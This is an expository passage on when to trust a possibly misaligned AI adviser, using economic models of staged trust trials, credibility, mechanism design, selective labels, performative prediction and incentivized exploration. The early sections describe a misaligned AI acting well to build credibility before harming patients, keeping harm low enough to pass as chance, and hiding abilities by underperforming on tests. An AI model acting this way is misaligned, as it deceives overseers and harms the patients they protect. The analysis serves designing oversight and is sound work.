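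In economics, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this kind of conduct in people. Someone must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may gain by exploiting that reputation. Sobel sees this as a reason for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. In the hospital's trial, a misaligned AI that treats the first patients well is building up credibility to exploit in the second round.

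### Raising the stakes step by step

With more than two rounds, the hospital can start smaller. Suppose there is no discounting and the treatment rate doubles every round for as long as no patient comes to harm. A misaligned AI that turns harmful in the first round costs the hospital $r_1$. If it waits until the third, it harms at a rate of $4r_1$ but has already helped at rates of $r_1$ and $2r_1$, so the net loss is still $r_1$. Under this schedule the AI gains nothing by choosing its moment. An aligned AI, meanwhile, brings $r_1(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots) = r_1(2^T - 1)$ over $T$ rounds. With a probability $\eta$ of misalignment, the hospital comes out ahead if

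$$(1-\eta)(2^T - 1) > \eta, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \eta < 1 - 2^{-T}.$$

The cutoff is 1/2 for one round, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. With discounting, the cutoffs stay the same, but the rate has to grow by a factor of $2/\delta$ instead of 2. A faster schedule would not raise the cutoffs, because the AI would then gain by waiting.

If a hospital puts the probability of misalignment at 0.8, two rounds are not enough to make a trial worthwhile. With three, it can treat 7.5%, then 15%, then 30% of the group, for an expected total of 0.045. At a probability of 0.6, the same schedule would bring 0.165, but starting with a 15% trial and treating 30% in both remaining rounds would bring 0.21, because the smaller first trial reduces expected gains by more than it reduces expected losses.

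Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studies partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other's motives. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson shows that starting small is the only equilibrium to survive a strong condition on renegotiation. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson looks at the most efficient equilibria. These generally start small too, but the trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly. Cooperation between good types is possible however pessimistic both sides are at the start. The hospital's cutoff is similar in that it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The hospital's position is simpler than that of Watson's partners because it sets the stakes alone and the AI has no reason to doubt its motives. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), *Starting small to communicate*,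 it is the sender who doubts the receiver's motives. Their model is a repeated cheap-talk game in which only the receiver knows how far her interests conflict with the sender's, and either player may control the stakes.

Gradual trust also has drawbacks, which Kartal, Müller and Tremewan measured in the laboratory in *Building trust* (2021). One player decides how far to trust a partner, who either returns the trust or defaults. The players exchange information only through these choices. In the baseline game, withholding trust pays the first player 24. A low level of trust pays 32 if the partner returns it and 20 if not, while full trust pays 56 or 0. The game repeats indefinitely, and some partners always return trust. The researchers compared this game with a version that offered only full trust or none.

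The largest group of players behaved as the theory predicts, starting with a low level of trust and raising it after each return. But offering intermediate levels of trust raised the two players' combined earnings in only one of four comparisons. In that comparison, some partners were computers programmed always to default, and trusting earned the first player relatively little. Many players therefore refused to trust when they could only trust fully or not at all. In the other three comparisons, most players were willing to trust fully from the start, and the intermediate levels either made no difference to combined earnings or lowered them.

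This is less worrying than it sounds for a hospital that can set any treatment rate. In theory, the player who decides how much to trust never loses by having more levels of trust to choose from, since she can ignore the extra ones. A trustworthy partner does lose, because it earns less while the stakes are low, but a hospital has no reason to count an AI's earnings. It does have reason to count the benefit lost by patients who go without treatment during the trial, but its payoff already includes that loss.

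### When outcomes are late or noisy

The two-round trial assumes that harm always shows. Suppose instead that the harm appears before the second round with probability $c$, and that otherwise the record looks clean, as it might with a slow side effect. A misaligned AI that harms the trial patients now has a chance of $1-c$ to do it again, so it behaves well only if $0.3c\delta > 2r_1$. The best trial rate falls to $0.15c\delta$. At that rate an aligned AI brings $0.3\delta + 0.15c\delta$ over the two rounds and a misaligned one costs $0.3\delta - 0.15c\delta$. The hospital's payoff is

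$$0.4\,(0.3 + 0.15c)\,\delta - 0.6\,(0.3 - 0.15c)\,\delta = (0.15c - 0.06)\,\delta.$$

At $c = 0.8$ this is $0.06\delta$, and at $c = 0.4$ it is zero. A hospital that expects to notice the harm less than 40% of the time should not run the trial.

When information is noisy, even a well-meaning adviser is sometimes wrong. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose private signals are noisy. They find that an opportunist can then manipulate others repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because each bad call could have been an honest mistake. They conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, rules that restrict trading by insiders may be necessary to keep prices informative.

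The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose an aligned AI's choices turn out badly for 10% of treated patients, and a misaligned AI limits itself to 12%. The hospital would have to treat about 900 patients before the gap reached two standard errors. By then the misaligned AI would have harmed about 18 more patients than an aligned one, and the hospital would still have only moderate evidence against it. But a misaligned AI that has to avoid detection can do only as much harm as could pass for chance. To limit the harm from a misaligned AI that it can't identify, the hospital has to know how often an aligned AI's choices would turn out badly.

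### Why a good adviser may lie

So far the aligned AI has done its best for the patients. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that a good adviser may have reason not to. In this model the adviser controls the information and the decision-maker (the receiver) acts. A good adviser has the same preferences as the decision-maker, while a bad one wants one particular decision whatever the facts. Earlier work by Sobel and by Bénabou and Laroque assumed that a good adviser tells the truth, but Morris lets her choose whether to do so.

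In one of Morris's interpretations, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and his financial adviser gets a signal about it that is right more often than not. She may be honest, or she may have surplus stock to unload, in which case she wants him to buy as much as possible. He hears her message, invests, sees how the asset did and revises his opinion of her. They then repeat this once with a new asset.

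In the second and last period, the adviser no longer has a reason to protect her reputation. An honest adviser reports her signal, and a biased one says "buy" whatever her signal. If the signal is right 80% of the time and the investor thinks she is honest with probability one half, "buy" leads him to invest 60% of his funds, compared with 80% if he were sure she was honest. An honest adviser therefore wants a good reputation, if only so that he will listen to good advice.

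Now suppose both types behave the same way in the first period. The investor's probability that she is honest starts at 0.5 and changes as follows.

| First-period advice | How the asset did | Probability that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy" | Either way | 1.00 |
| "Buy" | Well | 0.44 |
| "Buy" | Badly | 0.17 |

The honest adviser loses some of her reputation when she says "buy", even if she turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would have said the same. Morris proves this for every equilibrium in which the advice carries information. With the numbers above, if a biased adviser always says "buy", an honest one with good news about the asset will lie and say "don't buy" once the second decision is more than about twelve times as important as the first.

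When the honest adviser avoids saying "buy", the word becomes stronger evidence of bias, so the biased adviser has less reason to say it too. If the honest adviser cares enough about her reputation, no informative equilibrium exists in the first period, and the investor learns nothing about the asset or about whether the adviser is honest. This is odd because the honest adviser and the investor both want the investor to have the information.

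Morris separates three effects of letting the investor judge the adviser by her early advice. A biased adviser moderates her advice (discipline), the investor may learn which type of adviser he has (sorting), and an honest adviser may hold back (political correctness). Any of the three can dominate. The hospital's trial has only discipline and sorting, the two helpful effects. Below a rate of $0.15\delta$, the trial's whole benefit comes from discipline, and above that rate the trial is worthwhile only because of sorting.

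The hospital's fixed treatment rate helps keep the AI's advice honest, because the AI cannot recommend fewer treatments to look trustworthy. If the hospital let the AI choose how many patients to treat, it might suspect the AI of favoring treatment for commercial reasons. An aligned AI that expected to give advice for years might then leave out patients who would probably benefit, since each recommendation would make it look more like a biased AI. This reason for fixing the rate does not arise in a single round.

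### Trial and error with low stakes

A decision-maker could also ignore the AI's motives and just track how well delegation works. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a "delegation bandit", after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Nobody designs the information in this setup. In each round the decision-maker either acts for herself, as the receiver, or lets the AI decide for her, and then sees her payoff.

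Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations with the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm. This algorithm takes each option's average payoff so far and adds a bonus, which is larger for options the decision-maker has tried less often. It then picks the option with the highest total, so she doesn't give up on an option after a few unlucky rounds. In a variety of setups, the choices converged to the best delegation policy. They note that this is unsurprising because each option's expected payoff was fixed.

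Learning can still be slow. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or let Bob decide. Bob has better information but somewhat different values. Alice earns 2 on average if she opens every box, and the table of Bob's decisions implies that she would earn about 1.92 by delegating. She would need roughly 27,000 rounds of each option for the difference between the averages to reach two standard errors. But she loses only about 0.08 on average in each round she delegates, so the delay hardly matters.

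The assumption of a fixed expected payoff fails if the AI is strategic. Suppose the AI gives the decision-maker a payoff of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and -1 in every round after that. Its average payoff stays above the zero she would get without it for almost another 100 rounds, so she keeps using it that long if she compares only those two numbers. The algorithm's bonus keeps the AI in use even longer. By contrast, the hospital in the two-round trial uses information that average payoffs don't include. It stops after a single harmed patient because it knows that an aligned AI would never have caused the harm.

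Herrmann and colleagues recommend learning by trial and error only for low-stakes or repeatable decisions. They argue that higher stakes leave less room to learn this way, and that for one-off or high-impact decisions the decision-maker should instead work out in advance how the AI's accuracy, values and options compare with her own. In the hospital example, if the AI does harm at once, even a full-scale trial at a rate of 0.3 is worthwhile when $\delta$ exceeds one half, because the hospital suffers the loss once and can then use what it has learned. If the decision will not come up again, $\delta$ is zero and the trial has no value. A trial also has no value if a bad outcome would leave the hospital unable to continue.

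### Controlling an AI through its future treatment

In the two-round trial, the prospect of a larger role later keeps a misaligned AI in check for a while. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds a general theory around this incentive. The designer, a person or organization, commits to rules for the whole relationship. The AI reports what it knows and then acts, so it is both adviser and receiver.

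In each period the AI privately knows what it can do, what it wants, what it believes and how good its information is. It makes a report, and the designer decides what to permit and what reward to offer. The AI then gets a further private signal and chooses an action that it is able and allowed to take. The designer sees an outcome but may not see the action. Everything public is recorded, and later permissions and rewards can depend on that record.

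An AI can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Tian takes this asymmetry from a one-period model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

The designer has to ensure that the AI reports truthfully and then does as it is told. It isn't enough to check these separately, because the AI could lie first and then choose whatever action suits the lie. Leaving out the notation for histories, the condition is

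$$u(\text{honest, obedient}) + \delta V(\text{honest, obedient}) \;\ge\; u(\hat\tau, d) + \delta V(\hat\tau, d)$$

for every false report $\hat\tau$ that the AI could get away with and every way $d$ of acting afterwards. Here $u$ is the AI's payoff now, including any reward, and $V$ is the value to it of how the designer will treat it later. This is the obedience constraint of the one-round model with a term for the future added. In the hospital's trial, a misaligned AI gives up $2r_1$ now by helping patients instead of harming them, and gains $r_2$ in the next round, so the condition becomes $\delta r_2 \ge 2r_1$.

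Tian also solves a case in which the AI's private characteristics drift over time. The restrictions the designer imposes because of what the AI knew at the start fade geometrically. The restrictions that keep the AI obedient need not fade, because they depend on the strength of each period's incentives. The result supports giving an AI autonomy in stages, but the permissions don't have to rise steadily the way they did in the hospital's schedule.

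More accurate monitoring never hurts the designer in this framework, because the designer can always blur the results before using them. But using or revealing all the results can be a mistake, as Tian shows with an example. The example is Bergemann and Morris's government and firm again, with the AI in place of the firm and a designer who wants it to invest in every state. With the firm's payoffs, the AI invests half the time if the designer passes on the monitoring results in full, and 77.5% of the time if the designer blurs them optimally.

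This proves that full disclosure can be suboptimal, but the reason is ordinary one-round persuasion. A separate result shows the effect that needs several rounds. The designer can choose how much monitoring information to use without reconsidering the AI's current incentives only if that choice doesn't change the difference in $V$ between obeying and deviating. With normally distributed beliefs and monitoring errors that don't depend on what the AI does, this holds when the difference is linear in the designer's revised estimate, because adding noise doesn't change the average estimate. It generally fails when the relationship is curved. The hospital's rule is an extreme case, since it delegates nothing below a probability of one half and 30% above it.

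The framework requires the designer to know which kinds of AI are possible and to stick to the announced rules for the whole relationship. In the hospital example, commitment made no difference because the AI's aims were either the same as the hospital's or the exact opposite. If the AI has other aims, a designer who is free to change the rules may not be able to make the promises that keep it honest. Rewards and permissions work only on an AI that values them.

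In Tian's model, the designer decides how to use the monitoring results but not how the monitoring works, a choice Tian leaves to separate work. The hospital cannot fully separate these decisions, because its treatment rate determines both how much harm the AI can do and how many outcomes the hospital will see. It never learns how untreated patients would have done with treatment.

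## How past recommendations distort the data that follow

Even an AI that isn't hostile can leave a hospital with misleading records, because its recommendations determine whose outcomes the hospital can observe and can also change those outcomes. On a platform with many users, recommendations also affect who chooses what. These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. In the medical and lending examples below, the model is the adviser, and the institution is both designer and receiver because it decides what data the model gets and acts on the results. In the online platform examples, the platform is both designer and adviser, and its users are the receivers.

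### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a treatment would help 60% of a group, but the hospital doesn't know this. The AI estimates the success rate from past outcomes and recommends the treatment as long as the estimate is at least 0.5. The hospital starts with ten patients. The probability that no more than four of them benefit is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.17.$$

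If that happens, the hospital stops treating the group, so no new outcomes come in to correct the estimate, and it stays at 0.4 or below. The opposite error, accepting a bad treatment, gets corrected because the hospital keeps treating people. If the treatment would help only 40% of the group, it still looks acceptable after the first ten patients with probability 0.37, but the estimate then falls as outcomes accumulate. A hospital that follows this rule for many groups will eventually drop the bad treatments, but it will also permanently drop some good ones.

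Checking the estimate more often makes this worse. Suppose the AI updates it after every patient from the tenth onwards, and the hospital stops as soon as the estimate falls below 0.5. If successes are ahead of failures by $d$, the probability that failures ever overtake them is $(2/3)^{d+1}$. Averaged over the possible results for the first ten patients, the probability that the hospital eventually abandons the good treatment is about 41%. A larger first batch reduces the probability of stopping straight afterwards, to about 6% with 50 patients.

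A misaligned AI could exploit the rule by picking only ten patients, all of whom the treatment would harm. The hospital would then drop the treatment, and later patients in the group would miss out on an average gain of 0.2 each.

This is known as the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Testing a new model on such records therefore measures its errors only for people who were released or given loans.

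Retraining on those records can lead far from the right model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type, and the lender's model has a single parameter, which can only lower that type's score and raise the other's. Training on all applicants would set the parameter to zero, and the lender would accept everyone. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the lender rejects the larger group and sees only the smaller one repay, so retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. The lender then keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, with no evidence in its data that this is a mistake.

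In medicine, most outcomes can be missing. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with full treatment. Most of these patients died after doctors withdrew life support because the outlook seemed poor. The others died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment. A panel of 38 experts reviewed the cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% every expert who reviewed the case did. In 86% of cases, every expert who reviewed the case put it below 10%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have influenced their estimates.

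If developers count all these deaths as failures to recover, a prediction model largely learns when doctors give up. Leaving the cases out doesn't solve the problem either. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, compared models on 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, including 1,429 with unobservable outcomes. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with observed outcomes could give substantially different probabilities of recovery for the others.

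### Predictions that change the outcome

So far the recommendation has determined who gets observed, but not how a given person fares under a given treatment. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, which is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges customers more interest if it expects them to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

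Suppose that 20% of customers default if the bank charges nothing extra for risk, and that the default rate is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$ when the bank acts on a predicted rate of $\theta$. A model trained on the old records predicts 20%, but once the bank acts on that prediction, 30% of customers default. The retrained model predicts 30%, and the default rate rises to 35%. With further retraining, it rises to 37.5% and then approaches 40%. At 40%, the prediction matches the outcome, so an auditor would find the model accurate, even though the bank's use of it has doubled the default rate.

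Perdomo and colleagues define two ways in which a model can be the best one available. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when people act on model $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of prediction error. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ and a performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

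A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we evaluate each model on the data that its own use would produce.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature that the loss has as a function of the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

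$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and that each round shrinks the distance to it by a factor of at least $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2. The bank's $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance to 0.4 halves every round, as the sequence shows.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the event never happens if the prediction is one half or more and always happens if it is lower, as might occur with a traffic jam that drivers avoid when it is predicted. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable prediction exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even where a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable when the effects of prediction are strong. It proposes mixtures of models that are stable on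 average.

The stable and optimal models are the same if predictions have no effect on outcomes. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, if the default rate is $a + 0.5\theta$, the expected squared error of predicting $\theta$ is $a + (0.5 - 2a)\theta$. This error rises with $\theta$ when $a$ is below 0.25, so the best prediction is the lowest possible $\theta$. When $a$ is above 0.25, the error falls with $\theta$ and the highest possible $\theta$ is best.

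| Default rate with no risk premium | Model | Prediction | Resulting default rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Stable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | Optimal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | Stable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | Optimal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

In the first case, the optimal model predicts that nobody will default, which is wrong but keeps the rate at 20%. In the second, it predicts that everyone will default and drives the rate up to 80%, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all of them are the same. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so a bank that cares about defaults has to include them in its objective. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how much the loss changes with the data. For the bank, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4 in both cases, so the guarantee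 is of little use.

### When a harmful model passes its tests

Hospitals usually check a deployed model by comparing its predictions with outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check because it does harm. In the paper's example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

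Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumors and that 70% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other half, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. When the centre begins to use the model, overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. The AUC is the standard measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors. It is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two tumor groups.

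The same rise in AUC can also occur when the model helps patients. If the centre had treated no one before and the model led it to treat the patients with the better outlook, a higher AUC would mean that those patients now did better still. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a setting where the old policy treated everyone alike and the model splits patients by one yes-or-no feature. In that setting, you can tell harm from benefit if you know the old policy, whether the predicted outcome is desirable, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Their simulations produced harmful models with a higher AUC without assuming extreme treatment effects.

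A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, it has changed treatment only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration when doctors start to act on it, even though hospitals and regulators tend to look for stable calibration.

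Harm of this kind and missing outcomes can reinforce each other. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that threshold, and fewer of them might then survive without the machine. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because these patients would no longer receive it.

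### Ratings that depend on what people saw

Users of a platform choose items by combining its recommendations with their own tastes, and the platform receives ratings of an item only from those who chose it. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models this with $K$ items. Item $i$ has a quality $Q_i$, which is the same for everyone, and user $t$ adds a private taste $\theta_{it}$. The platform publishes a score $s_{it}$ for each item. The user treats each score as the item's quality, picks the item with the highest $s_{it} + \theta_{it}$, and gives it a rating of $Q_i + \theta_{it}$ plus random noise. If every score equaled the item's quality, all users would pick the item that was best for them.

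Ranking hotels by average rating can keep sending some guests to the wrong one, however many ratings the platform collects. Suppose two hotels have qualities of 3.2 and 3.0, and each guest has a 50% chance of liking each hotel's style, which adds 1 to that hotel's value for them. If the platform's scores match the true qualities, guests go to the better hotel unless they like only the other one's style. The better hotel's guests therefore include people who like neither style, and its average rating is about 3.87. Everyone at the worse hotel likes its style, so its average is 4.0, and a platform that ranks by averages will put it on top. Guests who don't like its style then start going there too, and its average falls. In the long run the two averages stay about level, the worse hotel is on top roughly 15% of the time, and about 7% of all guests end up at the wrong hotel for them.

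Schmit and Riquelme prove that this happens whenever users like each item with probability $p$ and the gap between the two best qualities is less than

$$\frac{(1-p)^K}{(1-p)^K + p}.$$

For the hotels this is 1/3, and the gap is only 0.2. Regret, the value users lose compared with always picking the best item for them, then grows in proportion to the number of users. The result covers any score that converges to an item's average rating, including those used in versions of the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm. More exploration of that kind doesn't help, because the ratings are biased. If users reported quality without their private taste, regret under plain averages would grow only with the logarithm of the number of users. People with unusual tastes would try the low-scoring items anyway, so the platform wouldn't need to add exploration.

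Simulations suggest that good recommendations can produce poor training data. With 100 items, a model trained on randomly assigned items did nearly as well as one given every item's quality, but a model trained on the choices users made under perfect recommendations did little better than no recommendations.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after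 the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their explanation is that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities and, because it rarely showed them such videos, had little data to correct the estimate until the campaign supplied it. The mix of recommended videos changed and stayed different after the campaign, which supports this account. But in those eight weeks the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, so some of the effect may come from new habits rather than a retrained recommender.

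### What randomization and correction cost

A hospital that has wrongly dropped the treatment with a 60% success rate can correct the mistake by continuing to treat a few randomly chosen patients. If it treats one in 20 of the next 1,000, it gets 50 new outcomes. Adding these to a record of four successes in ten has about a 90% chance of bringing the estimate back to at least 0.5. If the treatment is in fact bad and helps only 40%, the 50 patients lose a total of 10 on average. If it is good, the other 950 lose 190 by going untreated, and without the test losses would continue at that rate. These figures favor randomizing, but the risk falls on patients who would not be treated under the current estimate, and doctors may refuse. In the cardiac-arrest cases, a comparable experiment would mean keeping randomly chosen patients on life support. Elmer and colleagues used expert judgment instead,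 which took 1,032 expert-hours, and in 48% of the cases the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery reached 1%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to a random subset of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This avoids relying on the model's accuracy, but they leave open how to handle later updates to the model. Online platforms can randomize more easily, but Si (2023) points out in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* that if data from both groups train the same model, each group's behavior affects what the other group sees. Si proposes weighting each data point based on the estimated probability that it came from the group in question.

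Weights can also correct for selective labels without a new experiment. Suppose half of 100 patients are mild cases, 80% of whom would benefit from treatment, and half are severe cases, 40% of whom would. The true success rate is 0.6. If the AI recommends treatment for 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, 36 of the 50 treated patients benefit, so the recorded success rate is 0.72. Dividing each treated patient's outcome by their probability of treatment, then averaging over all 100 patients, restores 0.6. The weighted estimate is less precise because each of the ten treated severe patients now counts as five.

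This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of treatment and the records include everything that influenced the choice. A hospital that has stopped treating a group fails the first requirement, because weighting can't replace outcomes that don't exist. The second is hard to defend for the cardiac-arrest patients, as Shen and colleagues argue, because doctors decide partly on what they see at the bedside, and their decisions rest on the same judgments the model is supposed to support. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under assumptions of this kind and, for some measures of error, bounds without them. In the example of the 100 patients, the bounds run from 0.36, if none of the 50 untreated patients would have benefited, to 0.86, if all of them would, so they don't settle whether the average patient should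 get the treatment.

Narrower bounds require outside knowledge. Valdrighi and colleagues let the lender state a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then train the model against the worst case in that range. The result of each retraining stays within a limited distance of what complete data would have given, and the limit shrinks as the ranges narrow. To choose which missing outcomes to pay for, *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks them by how much each would reduce uncertainty about the risk of very bad outcomes, per unit of cost.

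The bank sees every outcome, so none of this helps it. It needs to know how the default rate responds to its predictions, which it can estimate from its own history. A prediction of 0.2 led to a default rate of 0.3, and a prediction of 0.3 led to a rate of 0.35. A line through these two points gives a rate of 0.2 at a prediction of zero. The bank loses this information if it retrains on only the latest data. But the line is right only if nothing else changed between the rounds. If a recession began, the bank would have to vary its interest rates at random to separate the recession's effect from that of its predictions, and some customers would pay more by chance.

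To correct biased ratings, Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking users how an item compared with their expectations. A user's expectations already reflect their taste, so the comparison removes its effect. They haven't tested whether people can answer this reliably, and the method doesn't help a platform that learns from viewing time instead of ratings. Random assignment would also remove the bias, but a travel site can't send its customers to random hotels. At most, it can try to persuade some of them to choose a hotel that few people have rated.

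## Getting useful data from people who may refuse a recommendation

Guests have little reason to try a hotel that few people have rated. Each guest wants the hotel that looks best now, and whoever tries the unfamiliar one takes all the risk, while later guests get most of the benefit. Economists and computer scientists call the problem of persuading people to take such risks "incentivized exploration."

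Only the platform, which is both designer and adviser, sees all past outcomes. It commits to a rule that turns them into recommendations for users, who are the receivers. In the basic model, users are short-lived and myopic. Each one arrives once, knows the rule, sees only her own recommendation, and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The platform wants to maximize users' total payoff and pays nobody. Its aims therefore differ from a user's only because it also counts the payoffs of later users.

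### Two options and a hidden record

Suppose option A pays 0 or 0.8 with equal probability, and option B pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Each option pays every user the same amount, so a single trial reveals its payoff. A is worth 0.4 on average and B is worth 0.3, so the first user takes A, and only the platform sees the result.

If the second user could also see A's payoff, she would try B if that payoff was 0 but not if it was 0.8. Everyone after her would reason the same way. The users' own choices would therefore create a selective labels problem, because if A's payoff was 0.8, nobody would ever find out whether B's was 1.

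Now suppose the platform keeps the record hidden. It recommends B to the second user whenever A paid 0, and with probability $q$ when A paid 0.8. A user who hears "B" doesn't know which of these happened. By following the advice she gains 0.3 on average in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so the obedience constraint is

$$0.5 \times 0.3 \;\ge\; 0.5 \times q \times 0.5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le 0.6.$$

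The prosecutor used the same method when he mixed some innocent defendants in with the guilty.

The third user is easier to persuade because the platform may already know that B's payoff is 1. That knowledge raises her expected payoff by 0.168, of which 0.15 comes from the cases where A's payoff was 0 and 0.018 from those where it was 0.8 and the second user tested B. In the remaining cases, which have probability 0.2, A's payoff was 0.8 and nobody has tested B. Sending her to B in all of them lowers her expected payoff by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which is less than 0.168, so she still follows the recommendation. From the fourth user on, the platform knows both payoffs.

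| Expected payoff | No information | Open record | Hidden record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second user | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Third user | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Each later user | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Once A has yielded a reward of 0.8, testing B lowers the current user's expected reward by 0.5 and raises each later user's by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The platform should therefore test B only if at least nine more users will follow.

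### Who should explore, and when

In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) found the optimal policy for two options with fixed but unknown payoffs. They assume that the payoffs are independent draws from continuous distributions, that the platform and the users share these priors, and that each user knows her place in line.

The optimal policy divides A's possible payoffs into intervals. If A's payoff falls in the lowest interval, the second user tests B. If it falls in the next one, the third user does, and so on. The policy starts with the low payoffs because a user who tests B then gives up less, so the platform can run the test in more cases before she would refuse. Learning about B in more cases also helps the platform persuade the next user.

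Let $i_t$ be the highest payoff of A after which user $t$ or someone before her tests B. User $t+1$ obeys as long as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_B - R_A;\; R_A \le i_t,\; R_B > R_A\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_A - \mu_B;\; i_t < R_A \le i_{t+1}\bigr],$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the payoffs, $\mu_B$ is B's prior mean, and each expectation counts only the cases listed after the semicolon. The left side is what she gains when the platform already knows that B is better. The right side is what she loses when it is her turn to test B.

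In their example, A pays anything between −1 and 5 and B anything between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. With an open record, the second user tries B only if A paid 0 or less. With a hidden record she tries it whenever A paid up to 1, since payoffs between −1 and 1 average 0, which is B's mean. The formula then gives thresholds of 2.46 for the third user, 3.57 for the fourth and 4.45 for the fifth, and the sixth covers the rest. (Kremer and colleagues print 3.23 for the third user and finish with the fourth. Their calculation counts her gain even in cases where B has turned out worse than A.)

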